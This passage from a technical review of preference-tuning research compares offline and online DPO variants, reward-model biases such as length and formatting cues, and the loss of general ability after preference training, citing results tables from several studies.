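Zhang and colleagues also built an offline method, DP3O, that uses the explicit reward model without any new responses. Ordinary DPO treats the recorded winner as certain to be better. DP3O replaces that certainty with a target probability

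$$t=\alpha+(1-\alpha)\hat p$$

where $\hat p$ is the explicit reward model's probability that the recorded winner is better, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight the original label keeps. The loss for a pair with margin $m$ is then

$$-t\log\sigma(m)-(1-t)\log\sigma(-m)$$

If $\hat p$ is 0.7 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the target is 0.85. The loss is lowest at a margin of ln(0.85/0.15), or about 1.73, whereas the ordinary DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

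The table shows win rates against the starting model, including runs in which the researchers flipped some of the training labels at random.

| Labels flipped | Offline DPO (%) | DP3O (%) | Iterative DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6 | 82.7 | 84.3 |
| 30% | 66.0 | 71.4 | 67.2 |
| 45% | 52.1 | 54.2 | 16.8 |

With no flipped labels, DP3O closed about 70% of the gap between offline and iterative DPO. When measured against the dataset's preferred responses, which were harder to beat, it closed only about 40%. So a substantial part of iterative DPO's advantage came from the explicit reward model rather than from fresh samples. DP3O did worse when a DPO model's implicit reward supplied the probabilities, so the softer labels alone don't explain this result.

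This is compatible with the finding that classification accuracy does not predict win rate, because Tang and colleagues measured how well the trained language model classified pairs, while Zhang and colleagues changed the model that supplied the labels.

When 45% of the labels were wrong, iterative DPO made the model far worse than before training, while offline DPO had almost no effect. Choosing the best and worst of eight responses may have made the problem worse, because extreme scores often have the largest errors.

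### Stored responses from a stronger model

If fresh samples are unavailable, a developer can choose between responses sampled once from the starting model and responses from another model. The findings so far suggest that the model's own responses should work better. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) tested this in six data settings and found that the expected order did not always hold.

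The researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 7 billion on two datasets, Magpie-Air and UltraFeedback. The responses in Magpie-Air came from a model stronger than both starting models, while those in UltraFeedback were worse than the starting models could write. The researchers compared training on the stored responses, on the best and worst of six responses the model wrote for each prompt before training, and on a random pair from those six. They ran each version with and without extra SFT on the dataset's chosen responses, which gave six settings, all offline.

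The table gives the scores that the reward model ArmoRM assigned to the DPO models on held-out prompts, multiplied by 100. Each score comes from the best of nine combinations of learning rate and $\beta$.

| Training responses | Llama, Magpie-Air | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 15.19 | 15.98 | 12.93 | 13.49 |
| Stored | 19.03 | 17.83 | 14.52 | 13.81 |
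| Own, best and worst of six | 17.61 | 18.20 | 14.91 | 14.84 |
| Own, random pair | 18.04 | 18.10 | 14.85 | 14.58 |
| Extra SFT, then stored | 19.43 | 19.01 | 14.43 | 14.17 |
| Extra SFT, then own, best and worst | 19.04 | 18.91 | 14.52 | 14.80 |
| Extra SFT, then own, random pair | 19.07 | 18.83 | 14.36 | 14.54 |

Both models did best on Magpie-Air with the stored responses after extra SFT, and on UltraFeedback with their own responses and no extra SFT. Good stored data can therefore work better than the model's own samples, at least when SFT first brings the model closer to that data. This also helps explain why, in the earlier experiment, good responses from the final online models didn't help an SFT model that was unlikely to write them.

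Another reason the UltraFeedback comparison favours the models' own responses is that ArmoRM both labelled those responses and scored the final models, while the stored pairs kept their original labels. This difference did not arise on Magpie-Air, where ArmoRM had labelled both kinds of pair.

Pairing the best and worst responses gives a clearer contrast than a random pair, and it usually worked better. But Llama scored higher with random pairs on Magpie-Air, by 0.43 points without the extra SFT and 0.03 with it.

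The best choice of data can also depend on $\beta$. Matrenok and colleagues found this with their method, QRPO, which trains on single responses and uses each response's reward rank among samples from the reference model. With Llama on Magpie-Air, the model's own responses gave better results at $\beta = 0.1$, but the stored responses did better at $\beta = 0.003$. They warn that the lower value suits narrow tasks but would be unstable in a large training pipeline, because it lets the model move far from its reference.

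Losses also differed in their effects when trained on the same stored responses. For the best Llama models trained on Magpie-Air, DPO's implicit reward rose with response length, while QRPO's did not. Both training signals came from ArmoRM, but DPO used only which response had won, while QRPO used how the scores ranked. Reducing scores to wins and losses can therefore bring back a length bias that ArmoRM was designed to limit, so fixed data is not the only source of problems.

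*CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning across languages, found a clearer advantage for on-policy data. DPO on the model's own responses won in 10 of 14 settings for EuroLLM-9B. When a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the responses instead, the gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero or slightly negative. The paper attributes this to which model wrote the responses rather than to their quality, but the smaller model may also have written worse responses.

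### Familiar prompts and new domains

Most of these experiments test models on the kind of prompt they trained on. Tang and colleagues even drew their evaluation prompts from the training set. Matrenok and colleagues used new prompts from the same datasets, along with AlpacaEval, which also consists of general chat requests. These tests show that fresh samples help a model learn its source task, but a method could improve performance on that task and still have a large generalisation gap.

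Lanchantin and colleagues tested transfer between tasks. Online DPO on maths raised AlpacaEval from 32.0 to 36.2 and Arena-Hard from 27.8 to 34.9. They describe this as little or no transfer, although the gain on Arena-Hard is larger than its margin of error. Both chat benchmarks contain some maths and coding prompts, which could explain part of the gains. Online DPO on chat lowered Math500 from 47.4 to 35.0, so using fresh samples did not prevent a loss of maths ability. They did not run these tests with offline DPO, so the results don't show whether it would have transferred better or worse.

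The comparison by Karouzos and colleagues includes a change of domain but no online version of DPO. Its GRPO model also finished 27 points behind DPO on Reddit, the source domain. This looks unusual beside the other experiments, since online training usually beats offline training on familiar prompts. The GRPO model's small generalisation gap may therefore reflect online training that worked poorly, for example because of the reward model or the hyperparameters.

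### Source cues in the reward model

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the large gaps of offline methods to their fixed source pairs, and expect online methods to specialise less. In online training, the responses change as the model changes, so training doesn't repeat a fixed set of source signals, and the KL penalty limits drift.

Sampling new responses during training usually leaves the reward model unchanged. If it learned from the source preferences that bullet points go with better answers, it will keep rewarding them in every new batch. Suppose bullet points add 1 to the reward regardless of quality, and the starting model uses them in 10% of its responses. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of using bullet points by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so it would use them in 99.96% of its responses. DPO has the same ideal solution for the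 same reward, so fresh sampling does not remove the bullet-point bonus from the objective.

Fresh samples change how long the model keeps learning the cue. In GRPO, if half the responses in a group have bullet points, a response with them scores 0.5 above the group's average from this cue alone. That advantage falls to 0.1 if 90% have them and to zero if all do, so training stops reinforcing bullet points only once the model always uses them. Length has no such limit, because one response in a group will nearly always be longer than the others.

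Lanchantin and colleagues used a reward model that preferred longer answers, and responses generally grew longer during online and semi-online training on chat. To limit this effect, they used a length-corrected reward to choose which checkpoint of each model to keep.

Tang and colleagues also found that their preference model became less accurate as online samples moved away from its training data, although it remained more accurate than the language models. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a small model supplied the labels for a version of DPO, and offline training did better than online training. The paper attributes this to the new responses no longer resembling those the small model had learned to judge, and suggests updating the reward model as the language model changes.

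Safety tests by Karouzos and colleagues show that fresh samples from the model may achieve little when the reward model comes from the source domain. GRPO with such a reward model left Llama at 39.5% on requests about violence. GRPO reached 95.6% when a stronger model generated target-domain data for both SFT and the reward model. Both runs used fresh samples, so the improvement came from the new data. The SFT stage may have contributed more than the reward model, since SFT alone on the same kind of data brought OLMo to 95.64%.

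A cleaner test, which none of these studies ran, would be to train one reward model on Reddit preferences and use it to label both stored and fresh responses for DPO. Comparing the news summaries from the two resulting DPO models would show whether fresh samples help in a new domain when the loss and the source of the preferences stay the same.

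## Whether preference training reduces general ability

Lanchantin and colleagues found that online DPO on chat prompts made Llama worse at maths. This looks like a loss of general ability, one of the three explanations for a gap in performance between domains. If offline training has the same effect, a model could do badly in a new domain because it has become worse at most things.

To find out whether preference training has reduced a model's general ability, evaluators have to compare the trained model with its reference model on tasks unrelated to the preference data, such as school maths. The generalisation gap doesn't measure this, because it would be the same whether the model's accuracy on school maths had risen or fallen.

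### Lost knowledge and changed answers

After preference training, a model can score lower on an unrelated task without having lost ability. Suppose the correct answer to a multiple-choice question is B. The trained model might write "the second option", reach the length limit before giving an answer, decline to answer, or choose C. A simple scorer that looks for the letter B marks all four responses as wrong, but only choosing C suggests that the model has lost the ability to answer the question correctly.

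*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) examines the "alignment tax", a common name for ability lost during preference training. Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B on preferences about company filings and tested it on extracting a company's ticker symbol, a section number and a date from short passages. Partway through training, only 61.6% of its answers matched the expected text exactly, but most of the others differed only in form, such as "1" instead of "Item 1". When Yuan counted these as correct, accuracy was 98.8%.

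Comparing a score with random guessing can also reveal a problem with format. In *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, Yang, Jia and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on eight sets of commonsense questions. They then trained it to follow general instructions, using SFT and several preference methods, and repeated the commonsense tests. The preference methods included SimPO, which drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token, and R-DPO, which adds a length term to DPO.

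| Training | BoolQ, yes/no questions (%) | HellaSwag, four endings (%) | Average of the other six (%) | Average of all eight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions only | 74.2 | 94.0 | 85.4 | 85.0 |
| Then DPO | 73.0 | 93.9 | 84.0 | 83.8 |
| Then IPO | 74.9 | 94.3 | 85.3 | 85.1 |
| Then KTO | 44.5 | 93.4 | 78.7 | 76.2 |
| Then SimPO | 33.6 | 63.9 | 77.7 | 70.5 |
| Then R-DPO | 25.3 | 59.2 | 79.7 | 70.4 |

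Random guessing gives 50% on yes/no questions, so a model that had forgotten everything should still score about 50% on BoolQ. Scores of 25% to 45% suggest that the models often wrote something the scorer could not parse as yes or no, or that they strongly favoured one answer. BoolQ and HellaSwag together account for 60% of SimPO's total drop in score and 71% of R-DPO's. Scores on the other six tests also fell by 6 to 8 points after KTO, SimPO and R-DPO, but the scores alone don't show how much of that drop was due to lost knowledge.

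After ordinary DPO, scores were only 1.2 points lower on average than the comparison model's. DPO may not have caused this drop, because the comparison model appears not to have had the SFT on general instructions that came before DPO.

Yang and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B with SFT and then DPO on maths problems. DPO raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 75.1% to 77.3%. Its accuracy on the ARC science questions fell from 58.9% to 57.2%, and on HellaSwag from 81.3% to 81.0%.

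They attribute forgetting to a change in the model's weights. In the layers they examined, DPO made the weight vectors of different neurons point in more similar directions, while SFT did the opposite. The effect was stronger when $\beta$ was lower. This is a small correlation, and the loss it is meant to explain is about 1 point. Their remedy preserves the angles between a layer's vectors by rotating them all together. It scored 85.4% on the eight commonsense tests, but DPO with LoRA, which does not enforce this, scored 85.0%, so preserving the angles does not seem to be necessary.

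### DPO compared with supervised fine-tuning

*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) has the widest set of tests. It combines 28 existing benchmarks, some of them modified, and sorts the results into three groups. The first is competence, which covers knowledge, reasoning, and robustness to rephrased questions and other languages. The second is default behaviour, such as answer length and which requests the model refuses. The third is execution, such as following formatting rules, using tools and keeping to instructions over several turns.

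Each result is a percentage change relative to the starting model, so a fall in accuracy from 50% to 45% counts as −10%. When a model's answer to a knowledge or maths question is not in the expected format, another language model checks whether it matches the correct answer. This prevents most format changes from looking like lost knowledge, and CapTrack measures format separately.

Thede and colleagues trained seven instruction-tuned models with 4 to 80 billion parameters on legal or medical data, using either SFT or DPO. In the main experiments, DPO had more data and a lower learning rate, so they ran another comparison with the same number of examples, mix of domains, learning rate and batch size for both methods. The average change was −2.43% and −2.71% for DPO in the two versions of the experiment, and −12.66% for SFT.

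The legal results suggest that DPO did not forget less than SFT just because it learned less. In the main experiments, DPO improved scores on a set of legal tasks by 4.3% on average, and SFT improved them by 2.3%. The medical results are less clear. SFT did better for all seven models on a test of causal claims in medical papers, but DPO did much better at writing medical advice that a judge preferred, a task closer to its training data.

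Much of SFT's average loss comes from changes in behaviour. After SFT on legal data, Llama's answers scored 35.8% lower on verbosity and Gemma's 39.3% lower. Gemma's compliance with incomplete requests fell by 54.9%, mostly because it refused them. Thede and colleagues note that some users would welcome shorter answers or more caution. But SFT also reduced knowledge and skills, by 4.3% in Llama and 11.3% in Gemma, mainly in maths and coding. DPO largely preserved knowledge and skills, and Llama's reasoning score fell by only 1.2% after DPO, compared with 8.2% after SFT.

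DPO's clearest loss of competence was in languages other than English. Scores on school maths and reading questions in languages such as Bengali, Swahili and Arabic fell by about 9% in the worst cases, mainly in Llama and Qwen models. DPO also made Llama refuse fewer unsafe requests (−7.1%).

DPO after SFT, using preferences between legal and general responses, reversed some of the damage. Llama's instruction-following score was down 13.5% after SFT but only 1.7% after both stages, so most of the lost ability was recoverable.

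The DPO runs also added an SFT term on the chosen responses to the loss, with a weight of 0.2. This term helps stop the chosen responses from losing probability, so DPO might do worse without it.

Thede and colleagues also tested GRPO, an online method, on three of the models with legal data. It did not protect general ability better than DPO. Scores fell by about 4% on average, similar to DPO, though Llama lost more in following instructions and producing the right format.

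### Larger losses on maths and instructions

DPO reduced general ability more in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026). They trained two instruction-tuned models on about 43,000 pairs from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, with separate runs for helpfulness and harmlessness. The table shows scores before and after training.

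| Test | Llama-3.1-8B before (%) | After helpfulness (%) | After harmlessness (%) | Qwen2.5-7B before (%) | After helpfulness (%) | After harmlessness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 68.78 | 66.22 | 65.66 | 73.49 | 73.02 | 73.00 |
| ARC-Challenge, science | 83.62 | 81.57 | 79.86 | 89.51 | 89.51 | 88.74 |
| IFEval, precise instructions | 80.55 | 70.68 | 74.12 | 76.37 | 70.38 | 73.53 |
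| GSM8K, school maths | 84.91 | 76.27 | 76.57 | 84.08 | 83.85 | 80.74 |
| HumanEval, coding | 66.46 | 62.80 | 60.98 | 84.15 | 79.27 | 84.15 |
| Average | 76.86 | 71.51 | 71.44 | 81.52 | 79.21 | 80.03 |

Scores fell least on the multiple-choice tests, MMLU and ARC-Challenge. Kim and colleagues scored these by comparing the model's probabilities for the options, so the model did not have to write an answer in the right format. Llama's losses of 2 to 4 points on these tests are therefore better evidence of lost knowledge than its larger losses on the other tests. Qwen lost less than 1 point on both MMLU and ARC-Challenge.

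For the other tests, the models had to write out their answers. Llama's loss of more than 8 points on GSM8K could come from worse reasoning, shorter solutions with fewer steps, or final answers the scorer did not recognise, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which. The preference data contain ordinary conversations written by an older model, so training may have taught Llama to answer less carefully. IFEval measures whether a response obeys rules such as a word limit, so a lower score there means the model is less useful but is little evidence that it knows less. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so Qwen's loss of almost 5 points after helpfulness training is a difference of 8 problems.

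Training on a random 5% of the helpfulness pairs gave Llama most of the gain in preference accuracy, which is the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the chosen response a higher probability. Accuracy rose by 3.16 points, compared with 3.76 for the full set, while the average on the five tests fell by 2.09 points instead of 5.35. Both runs made three passes over their data, so the smaller run took about 50 update steps and the full run about 1,030.

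The choice of preference pairs also affects how much general ability a model loses. Kim and colleagues scored each pair by how strongly the starting model favoured one response over the other per token, giving more weight to pairs where it favoured the chosen response. They split the data into five equal parts by this score and trained Llama on each part separately. The average score on the general tests fell by 0.08 points after training on the part with the weakest initial preferences, and by 3.48 points after training on the part with the strongest. They suggest that the model learns little from pairs it already ranks correctly, and that correcting a pair it firmly ranks the wrong way requires a large change to its parameters.

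Differences in length had a weaker effect, with a loss of 0.38 points for the fifth with the smallest differences and 2.19 for the fifth with the largest. The DPO margin, leaving out $\beta$, shows why length could matter:

$$\text{margin}=\bar r\,(|y_w|-|y_l|)+(\bar r_w-\bar r_l)\,\bar\ell$$

Here $\bar r_w$ and $\bar r_l$ are the average log-ratios per token of the chosen and rejected responses, $\bar r$ is the mean of the two, and $\bar\ell$ is the mean length. If the chosen response has 150 tokens, the rejected one has 50 and every token's log-ratio is 0.01, the margin is 1 even though training has changed the model without teaching it to favour the chosen response's tokens over the rejected one's.

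Their selection method, BALIGN, combines these two scores with a measure of how similar a pair's vocabulary is to that of the general tests. Training on the 5% of helpfulness pairs it selected cut Llama's average loss to 0.86 points. Most of its advantage over a random 5% came from nine coding problems, and on harmlessness the losses were similar, at 0.93 points with BALIGN and 1.08 with random selection. The comparison between fifths of the data is stronger evidence that the choice of pairs affects forgetting.

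### A 30-point loss on one task

Yuan's experiment shows that preference training can reduce a model's ability much more on some tasks than on others. The starting model had already had SFT on financial tasks. In most of the 549 training pairs, the preferred response was a long, detailed answer about a filing, and the rejected response was a shortened version without its numbers and dates. In the rest, the preferred response called the correct software tool and the rejected response called the wrong one. After training, Yuan tested the model on 160 questions for each of three tasks and averaged the results over eight training runs.

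| Task | Before (%) | After (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract three facts from a passage | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 |
| Write a tool call | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 |
| Choose one of five labels for a request | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 |

All eight runs lost at least 16 points on the labelling task. Some of this loss came from invented labels such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". By the end of training, 10.6% of answers were invalid labels and 25.8% were valid labels that were wrong. At most 6.25% of answers were valid but wrong before training, so wrong choices account for at least 19 of the 30 points lost. In the tool-calling task, 35 of the 45 new errors were wrong company tickers and only 3 were broken formats.

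The wrong choices rule out an overly strict scorer as the explanation, but they don't prove that the model had forgotten what the labels mean, since a new bias towards one label would have the same effect. The amount of preference data for each task doesn't explain the pattern. The data had no pairs for extraction or labelling, yet extraction barely changed, and tool calls got worse despite having their own pairs. Yuan suggests that labelling got worse because one-word labels are least like the long answers preferred in the data, though three tasks are too few to test this.

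The loss included an SFT term, with a weight of 0.5, that held the probability of chosen responses almost steady, but performance on the labelling task still fell. At least 96% of the growth in the margin came from rejected responses becoming less likely. Yuan did not train a model without the SFT term or one with the SFT term alone, so it is unclear which part of the loss caused the decline.

Early in training, scores fell almost entirely because the model chose valid but incorrect labels. After 20 of the 180 steps, accuracy on the labelling task had fallen by 8.6 points, but only 0.1% of answers had invalid labels. Invalid labels later peaked at 19.6% of answers and then declined, so a single test at the end of training would have missed the peak.

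### Successive rounds of DPO

Developers often train a model on one set of preferences and add another later, which can undo some of what the model learned earlier. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two objectives in turn, using four datasets and both orders. They measured the share of held-out pairs for which the model favoured the chosen response more than the original model did, so 50% means no change overall. The table shows this share for the objective trained first.

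| Dataset | First objective, then second | After first round (%) | After second round (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and Harmless | Harmless, then helpful | 67.0 | 61.4 |
| Helpful and Harmless | Helpful, then harmless | 66.1 | 55.4 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, then coherence | 86.1 | 80.1 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, then verbosity | 66.0 | 57.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 95.6 | 95.9 |
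| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 67.3 | 57.4 |
| UltraFeedback | Following instructions, then honesty | 85.1 | 87.8 |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty, then following instructions | 82.4 | 84.1 |

The second round of training lowered the share for the first objective in five of the eight cases, but never below 50%. Both UltraFeedback objectives improved, probably because they reward many of the same responses. Training on instruction-following alone had already raised the share for honesty to 84.3%. The objectives in the Helpful and Harmless data conflict more, and training for harmlessness alone lowered the share for helpfulness to 38.1%.

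If the two objectives conflict directly, their updates should point in opposite directions. Bhandari and colleagues compared the gradients and found them almost perpendicular in every case, with cosine similarities between −0.007 and 0.028. They conclude that indirect drift is a more likely cause than direct opposition. But noise in small-batch gradients pushes cosine similarities towards zero, so the measurement could miss weak opposition that adds up over hundreds of steps.

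These tests use stored pairs and cover only preferences, so they don't show whether maths or factual knowledge suffers. Successive rounds create an extra risk for general ability because each round uses the latest model as its reference. If each of three rounds halves the probability of a response, its probability falls to an eighth of the original, but DPO would measure only a halving in each round.

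### KL divergence as a sign of forgetting

The RLHF objective behind DPO penalises KL divergence from the reference model, so this divergence might predict forgetting. Some of the evidence is consistent with this. Kim and colleagues varied $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.5 and found that higher values usually preserved more general ability but gave smaller gains in preference accuracy. Thede and colleagues mixed the weights of their SFT models with those of the starting models, which reduced both forgetting and the gains on legal tasks. But in both cases, keeping the model close to its starting point also limited how much it learned, so neither result isolates the effect of divergence.

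Yuan measured divergence in the DPO-trained models directly, but only on the correct answers to the extraction task. It rose from 0.022 to 0.082 per token during training, while accuracy hardly changed. Yuan also measured the probability of the correct answers in all three tasks. The typical token's probability fell to 86% of its earlier value in extraction, 35% in tool calls and 23% in labels. The tasks rank in the same order by accuracy lost, but the two kinds of loss are not proportional. Tool calls lost nearly as much probability as labels but only about a ninth as much accuracy.

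For example, suppose a model gives the correct label a probability of 51% and a wrong one 49%, and always writes the more likely label. If training swaps these probabilities, the KL divergence is only 0.0008, but the answer becomes wrong. If training instead lowers a correct label from 99% to 60%, the divergence is 1.18 and the answer is still right. Accuracy depends on how confident the model was before training, which the divergence does not measure.

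Divergence also depends on the prompts used to measure it. A model's divergence on maths prompts may be higher or lower than its divergence on chat prompts. Divergence on the training prompts would be a useful warning only if it predicted drops in performance on other tasks across many models and checkpoints.

### Why the losses differ in size

The table compares the three experiments that report the most detail on both training and general ability.

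| | Thede and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Seven instruction-tuned models | Two instruction-tuned models | One small model after SFT on financial tasks |
| Preference pairs | 126,000, mixed subjects | About 43,000, conversations | 549, company filings |
| Passes through the data | 1 | 3 | About 2.6 |
| Parameters trained | All | All | 0.034% |
| Learning rate | 0.0000002 | 0.000005 | 0.00005 |
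| $\beta$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5, with log-probabilities averaged per token |
| Weight of SFT term | 0.2 | None | 0.5 |
| Loss | About 2.5% on average | About 7% for Llama, 2% to 3% for Qwen | 0.6 to 30 points, depending on the task |

The learning rate probably explains part of the difference. Kim and colleagues used a rate 25 times that of the main CapTrack runs and made three passes instead of one. But their Qwen model, trained the same way as their Llama model, lost only about as much as the CapTrack average, so the starting model matters too. This agrees with CapTrack, where forgetting varied between model families but did not consistently depend on size.

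The values of $\beta$ can't explain much. Two of the experiments used the same value, and Yuan's is on a different scale because it applies to a per-token average. Yuan's learning rate isn't directly comparable either, because LoRA normally needs a higher rate than training all the parameters does.

Training few parameters did not always preserve general ability. Yang and colleagues used DPO with LoRA and kept Llama's commonsense average at 85.0%, but Yuan changed even fewer parameters and the model still lost 30 points on one task. Yuan's very narrow data may explain the loss, though narrow data aren't always worse. When Thede and colleagues replaced their legal data with a general dataset, or left out the general part of the mixture, some abilities suffered less and others more.

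The way developers build preference pairs can affect general ability more than the subject of the pairs does. For example, training on responses written by the same two models lowered the benchmark scores of some of the trained models, even though the prompts were general.

Large losses of general ability seem unlikely to be the main reason for the gap in the Reddit summarisers that Karouzos and colleagues trained. They used LoRA with a learning rate well below Yuan's, and DPO improved Llama's news summaries. A smaller loss is still possible, like the 8 points Llama lost on school maths after training on conversations.

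## Ways to reduce the gap with target-domain data or robust losses

If the Reddit summarisers kept most of their general ability, training them on a little news data should improve their news summaries. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by adding news data at different stages of training. Developers without target-domain data can instead use a loss that trains the model to do well on a range of distributions close to the training data.

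### Adding news to supervised fine-tuning

The simplest approach is to add existing news summaries to the SFT data. These show the model what a news summary looks like, but they don't include preferences. The table gives win rates for Llama-3.1-8B. DPO used only Reddit preferences in every row except the last, where both SFT and DPO used synthetic news data.

| SFT data | News after SFT (%) | Reddit after DPO (%) | News after DPO (%) | Gap after DPO |
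|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 36.07 | 89.87 | 58.09 | 31.78 |
| Reddit and news mixed | 57.31 | 87.72 | 68.50 | 19.22 |
| News | 54.90 | 67.83 | 56.82 | 11.01 |
| News, then Reddit | 56.40 | 91.88 | 65.56 | 26.32 |
| News pseudo-labels | 83.37 | 95.79 | 78.50 | 17.29 |

Mixing news into the SFT data raised the final news score by 10 points and lowered the Reddit score by only 2 points. The gain was larger for OLMo-3-7B, whose news score after DPO was 66.90% with mixed SFT, compared with 41.70% when all its training data came from Reddit.

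The model with the smallest gap in the table also has the lowest news score. After SFT on news alone, DPO on Reddit preferences added less than 2 points in either domain. This may be because the Reddit pairs contained summaries that a model trained on news was unlikely to write. When Karouzos and colleagues inserted a stage of SFT on Reddit before DPO, DPO added 25 points on Reddit and 9 on news. But DPO took OLMo to 91.00% on Reddit and 60.40% on news without this extra stage.

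The order of the SFT stages also seemed to matter. Llama scored 56.40% on news after SFT on news and then Reddit, but only 35.22% after SFT on Reddit and then news. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that late training on news damages the summarising skill learned from Reddit. The scores don't fit this explanation well, because the model trained on news last still won 61.00% of comparisons on Reddit, slightly more than the 59.57% it reached after SFT on Reddit alone. Its news score was also within a point of the Reddit-only model's. The news stage therefore appears to have had almost no effect, though we can't tell from a single run whether this would happen again.

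The model trained on news and then Reddit provides better evidence about forgetting. Its news score rose from 54.90% to 56.40% after SFT on Reddit and then to 65.56% after DPO on Reddit preferences, so the two stages of Reddit training did not erase what it had learned about news.

### Pseudo-labels from a stronger model

Pseudo-labelling builds preference pairs for the target domain without human judgments. Karouzos and colleagues used a teacher model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, to write three summaries of each news article. They labelled every teacher summary as chosen and the original summary as rejected. They used the teacher's summaries for SFT and the pairs for DPO.

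This gave by far the best news scores, and most of the benefit came from imitating the teacher. SFT on the teacher's summaries reached 83.37%. DPO then lowered the score to 78.50%, while KTO and ORPO left it almost unchanged, at 83.01% and 82.38%.

The teacher might have helped simply because it writes better summaries than Reddit users. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues had the same teacher summarise Reddit posts and trained Llama on those summaries.

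| Training data | News after SFT (%) | News after DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Reddit data | 36.07 | 58.09 |
| Reddit pseudo-labels | 44.15 | 62.88 |
| News pseudo-labels | 83.37 | 78.50 |

After DPO, replacing the Reddit data with pseudo-labels added 4.79 points on news, and switching to pseudo-labels from news added another 15.62, so about three quarters of the total gain came from using the right domain. Size doesn't explain the result, even though the news dataset is three times as large as the Reddit one. DPO reached 77.08% with only 10% of the news pseudo-labels, and SFT, KTO and ORPO all did slightly better on news with that 10% than with the full set.

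Because 10% of the data was nearly enough, the model could probably already understand an article and pick out the main points, and only needed to learn what kind of summary was wanted. However, the pseudo-label runs started from the base model, so they show what that model could learn quickly, not what remained after DPO on Reddit. Continuing to train the Reddit DPO model on a small number of news summaries would test what remained more directly.

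These runs also approximate the reverse experiment, training on news and testing on Reddit. The model trained on news pseudo-labels won 95.79% of comparisons on Reddit, 17 points more than on news, although it had seen no Reddit data after pretraining. With SFT on the original news summaries alone, the win rate was also higher on Reddit, by 11 points. News summaries therefore seem to be harder to beat than Reddit ones, whichever domain the training data comes from. This difference could account for a third to a half of the 32-point gap after Reddit DPO.

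### The judge and the teacher's style

Pseudo-labelled models are tested much as they are trained, because the original news summary is the rejected response in training and the comparison text in testing. When Karouzos and colleagues had the judge, GPT-5-nano, compare the summaries in 200 of the training pairs, it preferred the teacher's in 96.5% of them. A model that learned to write exactly like the teacher would therefore have a win rate of about 96.5% on news, whether or not readers agreed with the judge's choices.

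The experiment with Reddit pseudo-labels doesn't rule out this problem. It shows that the teacher's Reddit summaries help less with news than its news summaries do. But the teacher may write about news in a style that the judge rates highly, and a model could learn that style only from the news summaries.

Better evidence comes from cooking questions, where pseudo-labelling raised Llama's win rate to 76.04% after SFT and 75.52% after DPO. The domain-aware judge, which lowered the scores of most other models, raised these by 1.56 and 3.48 points. This suggests the models learned something about cooking answers, although GPT-5-nano was still the judge. The domain-aware instructions also asked for a professional tone, which may favour the teacher's formal style. The most direct check would be to have people compare pseudo-labelled outputs with the originals, which Karouzos and colleagues did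 not do for summaries.

### Costs in variety and safety

Pseudo-labelling made the summaries much less varied. Across 16 summaries of the same article, semantic diversity was 0.07 to 0.08 after SFT, DPO, KTO or ORPO on pseudo-labels, compared with 0.46 after SFT and 0.24 after DPO on Reddit. SFT alone was enough to cause the drop, so it came from imitating the teacher and not from the preference loss.

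With pseudo-labels, PPO and GRPO scored 0.22 and 0.25 for diversity. Karouzos and colleagues say that online training preserves diversity, but both methods started from the pseudo-labelled SFT model, which scored only 0.07, so online training must have restored some diversity.

Less variety isn't always a problem for news, since good summaries of one article should agree. The pseudo-labelled summaries also contradicted one another less often. Repetition across different articles is harder to justify. Models trained on pseudo-labels used the same template for articles about food trends, a Greek island and football. It begins "The article discusses" and continues with what the author argues or describes. About 10% of their summaries followed this template, close to the teacher's 10.5%, compared with about 0.2% of the original news summaries and about 0.2% of those by models trained on Reddit.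 The judge scores one article at a time, so it can't penalise this repetition.

Mixed SFT avoided most of this loss of diversity. The model trained with DPO after mixed SFT had a semantic diversity of 0.21, slightly below the 0.24 of the model trained entirely on Reddit.

In the safety tests, DPO reversed much of the improvement from pseudo-labelling in one model, OLMo. After SFT on the teacher's careful responses, 99.78% of OLMo's responses on cybercrime and 95.64% on violence were unflagged. DPO on the same data lowered these figures to 74.52% and 63.14%. KTO and ORPO kept OLMo above 95%, and DPO did not have this effect on Llama. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO's contrast between responses can overwrite safe behaviour learned during SFT. Likelihood displacement could cause such a drop, as it did when Razin and colleagues trained models to refuse unsafe requests, but Karouzos and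 colleagues did not track the probabilities that would confirm this.

### Minimising the worst loss near the training data

Sometimes developers don't know the target domain in advance or can't collect data from it. Distributionally robust optimisation is a general method for this situation. It considers every distribution within a chosen distance of the training distribution $\hat P$, and minimises the average loss on the worst of them:

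$$\min_\theta\;\max_{P:\,D(P,\hat P)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\big[\ell_\theta(z)\big]$$

Here $z$ is a preference pair with its prompt, $\ell_\theta(z)$ is its DPO loss, $D$ measures the distance between distributions, and $\rho$ is the radius. Setting $\rho = 0$ gives ordinary DPO. Increasing $\rho$ covers larger distribution shifts but makes the model more cautious, because training then also accounts for shifts that may never happen.

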